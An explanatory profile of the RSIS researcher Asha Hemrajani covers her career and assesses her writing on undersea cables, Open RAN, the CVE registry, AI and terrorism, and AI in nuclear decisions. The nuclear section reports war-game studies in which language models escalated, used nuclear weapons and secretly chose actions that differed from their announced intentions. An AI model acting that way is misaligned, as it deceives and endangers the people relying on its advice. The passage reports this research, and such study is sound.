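# Asha Hemrajani: career, research and public commentary

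## Career from mobile telecoms to RSIS

Asha Hemrajani is a Senior Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), a research centre within the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. She trained as an electrical engineer, worked for many years in the mobile phone industry, and from 2014 to 2017 sat on the board of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Since joining RSIS in 2022 she has written on undersea cables, mobile networks, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

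### The three institutions

RSIS is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, set it up in 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies to study the region's uncertain security after the Cold War. According to RSIS's *A Review of 2022* (2023), the institute was also meant to give the Ministry of Defence intellectual support. The school took its present name in 2007, and the older institute continues as one of its centres. The school has kept its connection to defence, and in September 2026 Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave a lecture for the think tank's 30th anniversary, according to CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026).

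A senior official for national security and intelligence in the Prime Minister's Office signed the agreement that launched CENS in April 2006. Its first task was to study extremist and terrorist networks. By 2022 its researchers also covered cybersecurity, social resilience, online falsehoods and technological rivalry between states.

ICANN is the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, so that a name typed in any country leads to the same place. ICANN (2025) described its focus as the security and stability of these identifiers and the next round of new domain endings. Its board has 16 voting members and four non-voting liaisons. The board oversees the organisation's strategy and considers policies developed by ICANN's community of companies, technical experts, governments and users, as ICANN's *Board of Directors* page explains. ICANN works through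 contracts and lacks the authority of a state regulator, so a biography of Hemrajani on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, overstates its powers by calling it "the global domain names regulator".

### From radio engineering to equipment sales

Hemrajani, who is of Indian origin, grew up in Hong Kong and studied there and in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore. She has a Bachelor of Science in electrical engineering from Lafayette College in the United States, according to both the RSIS staff list and her entry in ICANNWiki, an online encyclopaedia about ICANN. She later completed an executive programme in international management at Stanford University's business school.

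RSIS's staff profile, *Ms Asha Hemrajani*, mentions "senior roles in the telecommunications industry" but names no telecoms employer. The firms and job titles come from ICANN's *Biographies of the 2014 NomCom Selected Nominees* (2014), published when she was about to join ICANN's board. *Biographies* lists her jobs in order but gives almost no dates. It credits her with over 20 years in telecoms and management consulting, which would put the start of her career in 1994 or earlier.

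Early in her career, Hemrajani designed and planned radio networks at Hutchison Telecom, a mobile operator in Hong Kong. This work involves deciding where to put base stations, which way to point their antennas and how much traffic each station can carry, so that callers keep a signal as they move and neighbouring stations do not interfere with each other. She also optimised networks already in operation, measured their performance and managed large projects.

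She moved from a network operator to Nokia, which sold network equipment. There she held several director-level posts for the Asia Pacific and Greater China regions. Her work still included network design, but also financial planning, business development, marketing and sales.

Her two most senior telecoms jobs were at Nokia Siemens Networks. The first was head of global sales for 3G/WCDMA infrastructure. WCDMA (wideband code division multiple access) is the radio technology behind many third-generation networks, which first made the internet usable on a phone for large numbers of people. According to ICANN, 3G/WCDMA was the company's second largest line of business and the one spread over the most countries, and she was responsible for its worldwide profit and loss. She then became head of business development for 4G/LTE radio, the next generation of the same equipment, where her job was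 to plan how the company would bring its products to market and sell them to operators around the world.

The company's history roughly dates these two jobs. Nokia and Siemens merged their network businesses in 2006, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. By October 2013 Nokia had bought out the Siemens half and the firm had become Nokia Solutions and Networks, according to Philstar's *NSN* (2013). The initials stayed the same, so "NSN" in a later biography could include a few months after the change. ICANNWiki's links on Hemrajani include a Nokia blog post of 10 December 2013 about the firm's 4G equipment at an event in Bangkok. If she took part in that event, she was still with the company a few weeks before her next job began.

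Several websites carry this career history, but they are not independent sources. *Asha Hemrajani* (2016), from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum (APrIGF), reprints ICANN's text almost word for word, and ICANNWiki cites ICANN's profile as its source. Organisations usually get such biographies from the person concerned. The biography is decent evidence for her employers and job titles, because former colleagues could easily contradict a false entry. It is much weaker evidence of how large a part she played in the "pioneering technologies" it credits her with working on, and nobody outside the companies seems to have published anything that would settle that question.

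### The ICANN board, 2014 to 2017

Hemrajani joined ICANN's board through its Nominating Committee, whose members come from the groups that take part in ICANN, including internet providers, domain name companies, other businesses and ordinary users. In 2014 the committee had six posts to fill, two of them on the board. It described its procedure in its final report to ICANN (2014).

Fifty-eight people applied between the end of January and 1 April. Twelve were women, and 22 came from Asia, Australia and the Pacific, the region ICANN (2014) later gave when it announced Hemrajani's selection. Committee members rated each applicant from 1 ("not recommended") to 4 ("excellent") and by mid-April had picked 15 candidates for the two board seats. The search firm Odgers Berndtson then interviewed them by telephone and assessed how well each managed a business, other people and themselves. In early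 June the committee cut the list to six. It wanted experience on a board or something equivalent, international exposure, a record in bodies where companies, governments and users share decisions, and some familiarity with ICANN.

The six each had an interview of 45 minutes to an hour in London in the last full week of June. The interviews were held at a hotel away from the ICANN conference so that other delegates would not see who was coming and going. On 28 June the committee unanimously chose Hemrajani and Steve Crocker, who was already the board's chair. An outside firm carried out due diligence before the announcement on 15 August. The committee published its process but kept its discussion of candidates confidential, so its reasons for choosing Hemrajani are unknown. Still, the 2014 biography carries more weight than an ordinary conference blurb, because by then a search firm and the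 committee had assessed her and she had undergone a background check.

Her term on the ICANN board ran from 16 October 2014 to 2 November 2017. She first sat on the Finance Committee and the committee for new generic top-level domains, which are web address endings such as .com (ICANN, *Appointment of Membership of Board Committees*, 2014). A year later she co-chaired Finance with Cherine Chalaby and sat on the Audit Committee (ICANN minutes, 2015). In November 2016 she became sole chair of Finance, joined the Governance Committee and left Audit (ICANN, *Appointment of Membership of Board Committees*, 2016).

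These lists show that Hemrajani chaired the Finance Committee but not the Governance Committee, which Chris Disspain chaired in all three annual lists. An undated biography on the ICA Institute's website, which she wrote partly in the first person, can easily be read as saying she chaired both, because it calls her "Chair of the Finance Committee, Governance Committee and observing member of the Risk Committee". The board's resolution thanking her at the end of her term, published by ICANN (2017), puts the word "Chair" beside Finance alone. Neither the lists nor the resolution includes her on the Risk Committee. She may have sat in on its meetings without an appointment, which would fit the word "observing", but the lists would not show this because they cover only appointed members and liaisons.

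The farewell resolution lists three more posts. Hemrajani served on the Accountability Mechanisms Committee, which deals with challenges to ICANN's own decisions, and was the board's liaison to two working groups from the wider ICANN community. One group was considering what to do with the money from auctions of contested domain endings, and the other was reviewing the role of ICANN's ombudsman, who hears complaints about unfair treatment.

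The board made some large decisions in those three years. In April 2015 it dealt with a five-year operating plan and requests for extra money in the 2016 budget, according to ICANN's list of resolutions (2015). Both were closely related to Hemrajani's work on Finance. That June the board began the search for a new chief executive, because Fadi Chehadé had announced that he would leave in March 2016. Hemrajani was not on the eight-member search committee, according to the names listed in Domain Mondo's *ICANN President and CEO Search Committee* (2015).

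The biggest change of the period came in October 2016, when the United States government gave up its oversight of the internet's central registry of names and numbers. ICANN created an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, to run the registry day to day. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2016) records that the board confirmed the affiliate's president at its meeting of 8 November 2016. Hemrajani was a director throughout. The board's resolutions are collective, and where the 2015 minutes mention a vote, they mostly report that everyone approved by acclamation, so these records reveal little about how she argued on any of these questions.

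### Consulting, mediation and cybersecurity

Her board work overlapped with a consulting job. According to ICANN, from 2014 she headed the Business Evaluation Centre at Knight Griffin, a Singapore management consultancy. The centre specialised in calculating the financial value of projects to help clients decide whether to go ahead with them. ICANNWiki instead describes her as an adviser to the centre. Its entry drew on an October 2015 version of ICANN's profile, so her role may have changed between versions, or an editor may have reworded the text. By March 2024, RSIS said she ran a technology consulting firm, which it did not name.

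Hemrajani's career also includes mediation. A mediator helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own settlement, whereas a judge or arbitrator imposes one. She had taken courses in mediation by 2014. A July 2021 revision of her ICANNWiki page lists her as a mediator with the State Courts of Singapore and the Singapore Mediation Centre. In her ICA Institute biography, she also mentioned panels in Hong Kong and Macao, and wrote that she believed in mediation as a "faster, cheaper and more efficient" way to resolve commercial disputes. In 2020 she and Eunice Chua published an article on technology in mediation in the *Singapore Law Review*, the only piece in her RSIS publication list from before she joined the school.

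The ICA Institute biography also dates from her move into cybersecurity. She wrote it after leaving the ICANN board, since she calls herself a former member. At the time she was consulting on telecoms cybersecurity and cyber risk, studying for an advanced qualification in the field and looking for seats on the boards of listed companies. The Lowy Institute's later biography lists a completed "ModularMaster in Cybersecurity by Design", in all likelihood the same qualification, but omits the awarding institution and the year.

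### Joining RSIS

Hemrajani joined RSIS in March 2022, according to the school's staff list of 1 December that year. She does not appear in the previous year's list, which RSIS (2022) drew up as of November 2021.

Her public work under the RSIS name began some months later. The first talk listed on her profile, on 16 June 2022, was about "zero trust", a security approach in which a network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting any by default. Her first RSIS Commentary, on India's ban on Chinese apps, came out on 19 October, seven months after she joined. RSIS Commentaries are short policy articles in which authors give their own views. On 21 October, *The Straits Times*, Singapore's main English-language newspaper, quoted her as a CENS Senior Fellow, according to the school's press log (RSIS, *ST Deep Dive*, 2022).

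### How her stated interests changed

RSIS has described her research in two quite different ways. Her March 2024 profile first listed the fragmentation of the internet, meaning the break-up of one worldwide network into national or regional ones with their own rules. It also listed data security, critical information infrastructure (the computer systems on which services such as power and banking depend), cybersecurity and corporate governance, and commercial disputes arising from cyber incidents. The list seems to reflect her career up to that point, including ICANN, board work and mediation.

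By June 2026 RSIS had replaced this description. The new version kept data security, cybersecurity and critical information infrastructure. It dropped internet fragmentation, corporate governance and commercial disputes, although RSIS still listed her as a court mediator. It added digital infrastructure, emerging technologies, the safety and security of AI, and how geopolitics and technology meet in national security, disinformation and terrorism. The Lowy Institute's biography has nearly the same wording.

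In 2025, the Indian research organisation ORCA used the new description to introduce her at a conference on China studies (*Who's Speaking*, 2025). In October of that year, the Singapore cybersecurity conference GovWare listed "AI safety and governance" as one of her areas (*Asha Hemrajani*, 2025). So the description changed sometime between March 2024 and 2025.

Her interest in AI predates the new wording. The March 2024 profile did not include AI among her research interests, but it listed a talk she gave on AI and cybersecurity in October 2023. Disinformation and terrorism call for more caution, because both were long-standing subjects at CENS, and a fellow's biography may adopt the centre's vocabulary whether or not she has published much on each topic. A list of research interests is good evidence of what a researcher wants to be consulted about, but her publications are needed to establish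 whether she has done the research.

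## Research on cables, networks and cybersecurity

As of June 2026, RSIS listed 18 publications by Hemrajani: two policy reports, eleven RSIS Commentaries, two journal articles and three opinion pieces for online policy magazines. The newest was a commentary from October 2025. The school's annual review included a revised version of another commentary in January 2026, but RSIS did not list the revision separately.

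Seven of the 18 are about AI, including deepfakes, and six are about cables, mobile networks and cybersecurity. The other five cover foreign investment, India's ban on Chinese apps, scam centres (two pieces) and mediation. Her infrastructure commentaries are a few pages long and link to news reports and official documents. Most end with advice for Singapore or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

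At least five of the publications have co-authors. The number may be higher, because her profile lists co-authors only for work published outside RSIS. For example, it lists the submarine cable report without other names, although four people wrote it.

### The 2024 report on Singapore's submarine cables

Submarine cables, which are optical fibre lines on the seabed, carry more than 99 per cent of Singapore's international telecoms traffic. Beckman, Hemrajani and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Security of Singapore’s Submarine Cables*, counted 26 cables that came ashore at seven landing stations. A year earlier, the government had announced that it wanted to double its cable-landing capacity within ten years.

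Two of Hemrajani's three co-authors, Robert Beckman and Tara Davenport, specialise in the law of the sea at the National University of Singapore. The third, Sean Tan, is an analyst at CENS. The four did not indicate who wrote what. Beckman and Davenport probably wrote the long passages on criminal jurisdiction, while the parts on network management and cybersecurity rules are closer to Hemrajani's field.

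Most cable damage is accidental, from ships' anchors and fishing gear. The paper also raises concerns about sabotage, which is hard to tell from an accident because an ordinary civilian ship with dredging or cutting equipment can break a cable. Drawing on a 2022 study for the European Parliament, it lists explosives and submarines as more sophisticated methods, along with cyberattacks on the systems that operators use to manage cables remotely. It does not estimate how likely such attacks are or what a long outage would cost Singapore.

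Singapore already followed much of the cable industry's advice. A single regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), handles questions about cables, and port rules ban anchoring in some areas. Few cables break in Singapore's waters, partly because those waters are small. The bigger risk is in neighbours' waters and on the high seas, where a saboteur is more likely to strike and Singapore has little power to protect a cable.

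The first recommendation was a tougher criminal law. Under the Telecommunications Act, damaging a telecoms cable carries a fine of up to S$50,000 or up to three years in prison. The Penal Code allows up to ten years for mischief that disrupts telecoms or another key service. Both offences cover acts in Singapore's territory and territorial waters, but it is unclear whether the Penal Code offence reaches further. In *Ng Kok Wai v. Public Prosecutor* (2023), the High Court ruled that the code could apply abroad only if one provision makes the foreign act an offence and another lets Singapore's courts try it.

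Article 113 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to punish damage to cables beyond territorial waters by their own ships or by people under their jurisdiction. Beckman and colleagues recommended writing this into Singapore law. They also suggested a much broader offence, covering anyone who damages a cable that lands in Singapore, wherever the damage occurs. They based this on the "effects doctrine", under which a state may punish acts abroad that have effects at home. Singapore would still have to find and arrest the suspect.

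A recent case in Finland shows how hard that can be. The anchor of an oil tanker, the Eagle S, damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia on Christmas Day 2024. Attempts to prosecute the ship's senior officers were still under way in October 2026, according to *UK proposes 14-year prison terms for undersea cable sabotage* (Martin, 2026). The grid operator estimated the repair cost at €50 million to €60 million, far more than Singapore's S$50,000 fine. Britain has since proposed unlimited fines and up to 14 years in prison, replacing an 1885 law that set a maximum fine of £1,000.

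The report also recommended that Singapore explicitly designate cables and landing stations as critical information infrastructure under its Cybersecurity Act. Operators of such systems must take security measures and report incidents, and can face fines, prison or the loss of their licence if they do not. The government does not publish which systems it has designated, so cables may already be among them. An explicit designation would at least make clear that operators had to report every break, whether caused by vandalism, war or an accident. The European Union had already called for reports of cable incidents in a directive of December 2022.

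The authors proposed annual exercises in which officials, cable operators and repair firms would rehearse responding to a cut cable or a cyberattack. They also wanted companies to report malicious activity to IMDA, which would pass the information to other agencies. These standard cybersecurity measures would mostly help Singapore respond after damage had happened.

The most practical proposal for distant waters was to use the Information Fusion Centre, a regional centre that shares information about piracy and other threats at sea. Cable companies would report faults to their government immediately, and the government would pass the time and approximate place to its representative at the centre. Staff there would use satellites and ships' tracking signals to identify vessels near the break. If they suspected sabotage, they would ask nearby naval ships from member states to investigate. A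 saboteur can switch off a tracking signal, but the plan would at least give investigators a list of ships quickly.

The paper also gives a good explanation of why ASEAN had not already done something similar. ASEAN's digital ministers, who belong to its economic wing, handle cables, while the defence, foreign and home affairs ministers, who belong to its security wing, handle sabotage. ASEAN had therefore agreed guidelines in 2019 to speed up repair permits but had done nothing about deliberate damage.

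### What Singapore has done since

In *Securing Singapore's Undersea Cables* (2025), Hemrajani covered two international efforts to make cables more secure and resilient. The first is the New York Principles, a joint statement by governments that Singapore endorsed in September 2024. The principles call for safe design, suppliers with transparent ownership, and respect for the law of the sea. The second is an advisory body that the UN's telecoms agency and the cable industry set up in November 2024. Singapore has a representative on it, and it works mainly on repair, maintenance and spare capacity.

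Most of this commentary compiles public information. Hemrajani cited 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide and three cuts in the Red Sea in March 2024 that affected a quarter of the routes between Asia and Europe. She attributed the growing dependence on cables to the expansion of digital trade and the AI boom. She supported the point about digital trade with forecasts for ASEAN's digital economy but gave no traffic figures for AI. Such figures are needed because much of the heavy data traffic in AI training stays inside a data centre, so the extra load on cables depends on how much data and how many user requests cross borders.

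Singapore has also kept adding cables. *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 28, with at least 13 more in development. Vietnam, by contrast, had only five cables in February 2023, when disruptions to all of them affected about 75 per cent of its bandwidth, according to Fulcrum's *Undersea Cable Risks in Hormuz*. Tan Kiat How, speaking for the Singapore government in Parliament, attributed Singapore's resilience to the number and diversity of its connections, according to CNA's *Tan Kiat How on vigilance against submarine cable disruptions* (2026).

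In July 2026 Singapore tightened its rules for critical information infrastructure, making board members of the companies that own such systems accountable for cybersecurity (Lee, 2026, *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*). This would affect cable operators if the government has designated their systems. But none of these steps creates the criminal offence or the explicit designation that the 2024 report recommended. Cable repair also remains a problem in the region. Fulcrum found that ASEAN has no unified system for timely repairs.

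RSIS has continued to work on the subject, though not always with Hemrajani as an author. *Government Strategies for Securing Subsea Infrastructure in Europe and Asia* (Girardi and Tan, 2025) presents the findings of an expert workshop held in Singapore in October 2025. Tan was one of Hemrajani's co-authors in 2024.

### Cables and competition with China

Hemrajani's first cable commentary, *The Quad Partnership for Cable Connectivity and Resilience* (2023), dealt with a programme that the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) launched in May 2023. She described two perceived risks, physical damage and China's Digital Silk Road. Through the Digital Silk Road, China lends developing countries money for digital infrastructure and could gain influence over technical standards and opportunities to spy.

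Her argument about spying rests on Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law, which she read as allowing intelligence agencies to demand data from Chinese companies, including data from cables they build or maintain. She acknowledged that the United States had also tapped cables, but thought China's case was different because its law mandated wholesale tapping and nobody could challenge this in court. That claim is stronger than her own evidence, because earlier in the same piece she wrote only that the law "could be applicable" to these companies and mentioned repeated claims that China had never enforced it.

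As Hemrajani described the Quad's plans, Australia would offer technical help and advice on regulation, and would join Japan and the United States in paying for new cables, including in Micronesia. She guessed that India would supply fibre because it was one of the world's five largest net exporters of it, though fibre is only one component of an undersea cable. She advised ASEAN countries to use the programme to build their own capacity, technical knowledge, regulations and disaster plans. She thought this would make them more independent and better able to prevent interception.

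### The case for Open RAN

Hemrajani's telecoms experience is easiest to see in *The Case for Open RAN* (2023). A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's central systems. It includes antennas, radios and the equipment that processes their signals. She had designed such networks and sold equipment for them.

An operator usually buys all the radio access network (RAN) equipment for one area from a single company, because different makers' products do not work well together. Open RAN sets common standards for the connections between the parts, so an operator could, for example, buy radios from one company and signal-processing software from another. Hemrajani blamed the present lock-in on the lack of off-the-shelf hardware, but that is only part of the explanation, because a supplier can run its software on standard computers and still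 keep competitors out if the connections are proprietary.

She expected Open RAN to bring more suppliers, lower costs and faster innovation. She also saw a security benefit, because Singapore relied on only two major suppliers. She recommended that the country's government-funded Open RAN test centre focus on making different companies' products work together, and suggested using the technology in defence and other sensitive networks to save money.

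Hemrajani disputed the common view that Open RAN was an American project to avoid Huawei and ZTE, the two big Chinese equipment makers. Her best argument was that China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator, was a founding member of the industry group behind it. The company's experts co-chaired more than half of the group's 17 working and research groups. Huawei and ZTE mostly stayed away, probably, she thought, to protect their strong market position. She attributed the Chinese companies' different behaviour to whether they bought or sold equipment. Her conclusion also favoured new competitors over established suppliers such as Nokia, her former employer.

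The piece is much weaker on security. Hemrajani named security as one of Open RAN's two biggest challenges but explained only the other, the difficulty of making products work together. The usual objection is that each additional supplier and open connection gives attackers another possible way in, and that it can be harder to tell who is responsible for a flaw. Takshashila Institution's *Open RAN* (2023), published in India two weeks after her commentary, reported doubts about whether the technology could deliver the expected gains in security and supply. Wilson Center's *Open RAN and 5G* also questioned the national security "hype" in the United States.

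Her warning about compatibility has held up well. ORF Middle East, a think tank, describes compatibility as Open RAN's main unfinished task. It also reports that EchoStar, the American operator often cited as proof that Open RAN could work commercially, has left the carrier business. Mavenir, one of the technology's most committed suppliers, has stopped making radio hardware. This weakens her argument that Open RAN would increase the choice of suppliers.

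### The CVE registry

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public registry of security flaws in software and hardware. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the registry, or to one of many authorised bodies, including Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The flaw receives a number and a public record, so software companies, governments and security teams can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Hemrajani and Zheng (2025), in *The CVE Funding Crisis*, compared the numbers to vehicle registrations, without which the police could not keep track of cars.

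In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing vulnerability records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*.

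Hemrajani and Zheng argued that the world should not depend so heavily on one American registry. They doubted that the United Nations could run it, because companies and individuals contribute most of the research. They also thought that handing it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would raise problems of cost and administration. They considered Singapore too small to build a useful registry on its own, and suggested that it host a decentralised database with copies in partner countries across ASEAN, so that the information would stay available if one site failed.

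Copies would not have solved the problem of April 2025, however, because the old records were safe and the danger was that nobody would issue new CVE numbers. ASEAN would need its own authority to assign numbers, and other countries would have to recognise them. The paper did not explain how this would work. It pointed to the EU's new vulnerability database as a way to reduce dependence on MITRE, but that database also uses CVE numbers, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes. The paper did not discuss two other responses to the crisis, a new CVE Foundation and a decentralised system from Luxembourg, though The Stack had covered both in April in *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

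They also did not compare CVE with the internet's central registry, which the United States stopped overseeing while Hemrajani was on ICANN's board. Her experience of that change could have helped them judge whether CVE might make a similar move.

*The CVE Defunding Scare*, the version in the RSIS annual review, added that attackers can use AI to exploit a new flaw within hours. It also described other American cuts to sharing information about cyberattacks, and presented the shared database more clearly as a project for all of ASEAN. But it introduced an error by attributing the April announcement to the Trump administration, when the warning had come from MITRE.

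Both versions warned that the money was guaranteed only until March 2026, but the feared gap did not occur. The registry's board heard on 21 January that there was "no funding cliff in March", according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2026). CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the registry appeared to have gained a protected place in CISA's budget. The minutes were published only later, so the annual review could hardly have included this news.

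The paper's broader concern about dependence on one government still stands. According to CSO Online, MITRE refused to show the contract to a member of the registry's board, and some Europeans remained uneasy about relying on a single American agreement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that members of Congress considered giving the programme a firmer legal basis, but officials warned that strict rules could make it harder to adapt.

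By autumn the more urgent problem was the number of flaws. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that AI was helping researchers find them faster, and that the registry had published more than 67,000 by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast for the year. CISA proposed changes to improve the records, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress. An ASEAN registry that issued its own numbers would face the same growing workload.

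### Investment, apps and scam centres

Hemrajani's other policy report, from August 2023, surveys how governments screen foreign investment and considers what this means for Singapore. Such screening lets a government review or block foreign purchases that might threaten national security, such as the purchase of a telecoms company. Her related 2022 commentary discusses India's app ban and its connection to Singapore.

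In August 2024 she and Mae Chow wrote for Fulcrum about closer cybersecurity cooperation between ASEAN and Japan. Her March 2025 RSIS Commentary covers the human trafficking linked to Southeast Asia's scam centres. In July 2025 she and Liu WeiYi asked in *The Interpreter* whether Malaysia could persuade ASEAN to move beyond its principle of non-interference and deal with the scam crisis in Myanmar.

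## Commentary on artificial intelligence

Hemrajani's early articles on AI, from 2023 and 2024, are mostly about people who use it to deceive others. In 2025 she wrote first about officials who take advice from AI systems, and then about systems that act on their own. She wrote each of her three 2025 articles on AI with a co-author, and none of the pairs indicated who wrote what.

### Deepfakes, memes and terrorism

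A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or recording that imitates a real person or event. In her first article on the subject, an opinion piece in *The Diplomat* in March 2023, Hemrajani asked whether the rest of Asia should follow China's new deepfake legislation. In 2024 she wrote about deepfakes again, and also about memes.

Memes are harder to regulate. A law can require labels on synthetic media, which help viewers who might mistake a fake for real footage, but a meme can spread a message without fooling anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 CSIS brief, makes the related point that viewers need not fully believe a fake in terrorist propaganda, because confusion or outrage may be enough for the group that made it.

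Hemrajani had written about the same subject in *The Use of AI in Terrorism*, which RSIS published in August 2024. She expected AI to help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and financing, because the tools had become cheap and easy to use.

Her evidence is strongest on propaganda. A media organisation linked to al-Qaeda had circulated posters that appeared to contain AI-generated images. Analysts thought the designers had probably made plain images with free tools and added the slogans afterwards, which avoided breaking the tools' content rules. A February 2024 study examined 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced items from accounts that supported Islamic State. Some of these supporters got past the filters on Instagram and Facebook by blurring the group's flag or putting a sticker over it. Hemrajani concluded that they had become highly skilled, but adding a sticker takes little skill, so the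 example is better evidence that the filters were weak. She gave no figures on how many people saw the material or found it persuasive.

The section on recruitment relies on warnings in a United Nations study and on an experiment in which a chatbot "recruited" Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation. It contains no case of a real recruit. On financing, her main concern was that a terrorist could use a deepfake to open a bank account under a false name, since some banks check new customers' identities by video call. She cited a finding by Sensity that most of the popular face-checking products were severely vulnerable to deepfakes. Sensity works in fraud detection, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. She also suggested that terrorists could use AI to trade cryptocurrency more profitably or to steal it, but her figures were for cryptocurrency theft in general, and she did not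 connect the thefts to terrorists.

Later evidence supports her comments on propaganda. CSIS reports that an al-Qaeda affiliate has offered workshops on using AI to make visual propaganda. Islamic State's branch in Khorasan produced deepfake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. The brief predicts that AI will help terrorists raise money mainly through ordinary fraud, such as phishing and fake charities, which fits her worry about false identities better than her worry about trading software. On recruitment, the brief warns that extremist chatbots could act as mentors to isolated people, but adds that most propaganda fails and most isolated people never become terrorists. It predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

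Hemrajani's three categories leave out the planning of attacks. Indian investigators said the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives. A limit of her main remedy, stronger guardrails on AI tools and social media, has also become clearer since 2024. In May 2026, anyone could download more than 368,000 text-generating models from the website Hugging Face, and many independent developers have little reason to build in guardrails.

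### Nuclear weapons

In *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), Alvin Chew and Hemrajani, both Senior Fellows at RSIS, argued that AI is too risky for nuclear decisions even if it only advises the people who make them.

They gave several reasons. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, but they have little to learn from here because states keep nuclear operations secret and nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Deterrence also depends on reading an opponent's intentions, and they thought AI could not detect human deception. They added that an officer given an AI recommendation would feel less pressure over a launch, making one more likely.

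Their example of human judgement was Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who in 1962 persuaded a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Because the captain was also human, the story mainly supports having more than one person involved.

Many governments promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in a decision that a machine supports. Chew and Hemrajani found this too vague and wanted states to define what the person does. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which software handles every step from satellite data to a confident recommendation, and the national leader then decides. The leader is in the loop but knows only what the software has reported, and people tend to defer to computers.

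The authors overstated what governments had already agreed when they wrote that the United States and China wanted humans involved in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system that covers everything from early warning to launch orders. The two presidents' declaration of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as two other RSIS authors explain (Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Both countries have been exploring AI for the rest of the system.

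#### The study of five language models

Chew and Hemrajani's main evidence was a Stanford University brief on five language models. The brief drew on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers used three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each ten times per model.

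They scored every action for severity. A step towards peace counted as −2, military posturing as 4, non-nuclear violence as 28 and a nuclear strike as 60. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. The average score for GPT-3.5 in the calm world rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

Most of the models rarely or never launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, strikes made up between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of all actions, depending on the starting scenario. For GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, the figure was about 7 per cent. Rivera and colleagues warned that this version did not represent the models that companies release.

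Chew and Hemrajani described these as simulations of nuclear crises, but none of the three scenarios started with one. The models also acted without human oversight, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI as an adviser. Chew and Hemrajani blamed the escalation on machine learning's reliance on "rational thinking", but some of the models' reasoning was hardly rational. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The study's researchers offered a different, untested explanation, that the models had learned from academic writing that deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they calm down.

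#### Newer tests and the case for limited use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models with multiple-choice questions. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and most of these were threats. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. This inconsistency supports Chew and Hemrajani's call for caution at least as well as the escalation does, because it makes a model hard to test or trust as an adviser.

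In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The models used nuclear weapons much more readily than those in the 2024 study. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

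These games also weaken one of Chew and Hemrajani's arguments. The models bluffed, tracked their rivals' reputations and often predicted their moves well, so they were not helpless against deception. But they failed at some of the most dangerous moments. Gemini, for example, noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted restraint and lost.

Lin agrees that relying on AI advice in a crisis is risky, because a mistake could be catastrophic and there is no clear right answer to check the advice against. But Lin sees room for AI elsewhere in the nuclear system, such as predicting when missile parts will fail or controlling access to weapons. A use is safer if errors do little harm, people have time to review the output and the rest of the system can work without it. These criteria are more useful to a defence ministry than a general warning about AI. Chew and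 Hemrajani's objections apply mainly to using language models for advice on a launch, and they did not discuss maintenance or access control.

#### A bias towards de-escalation

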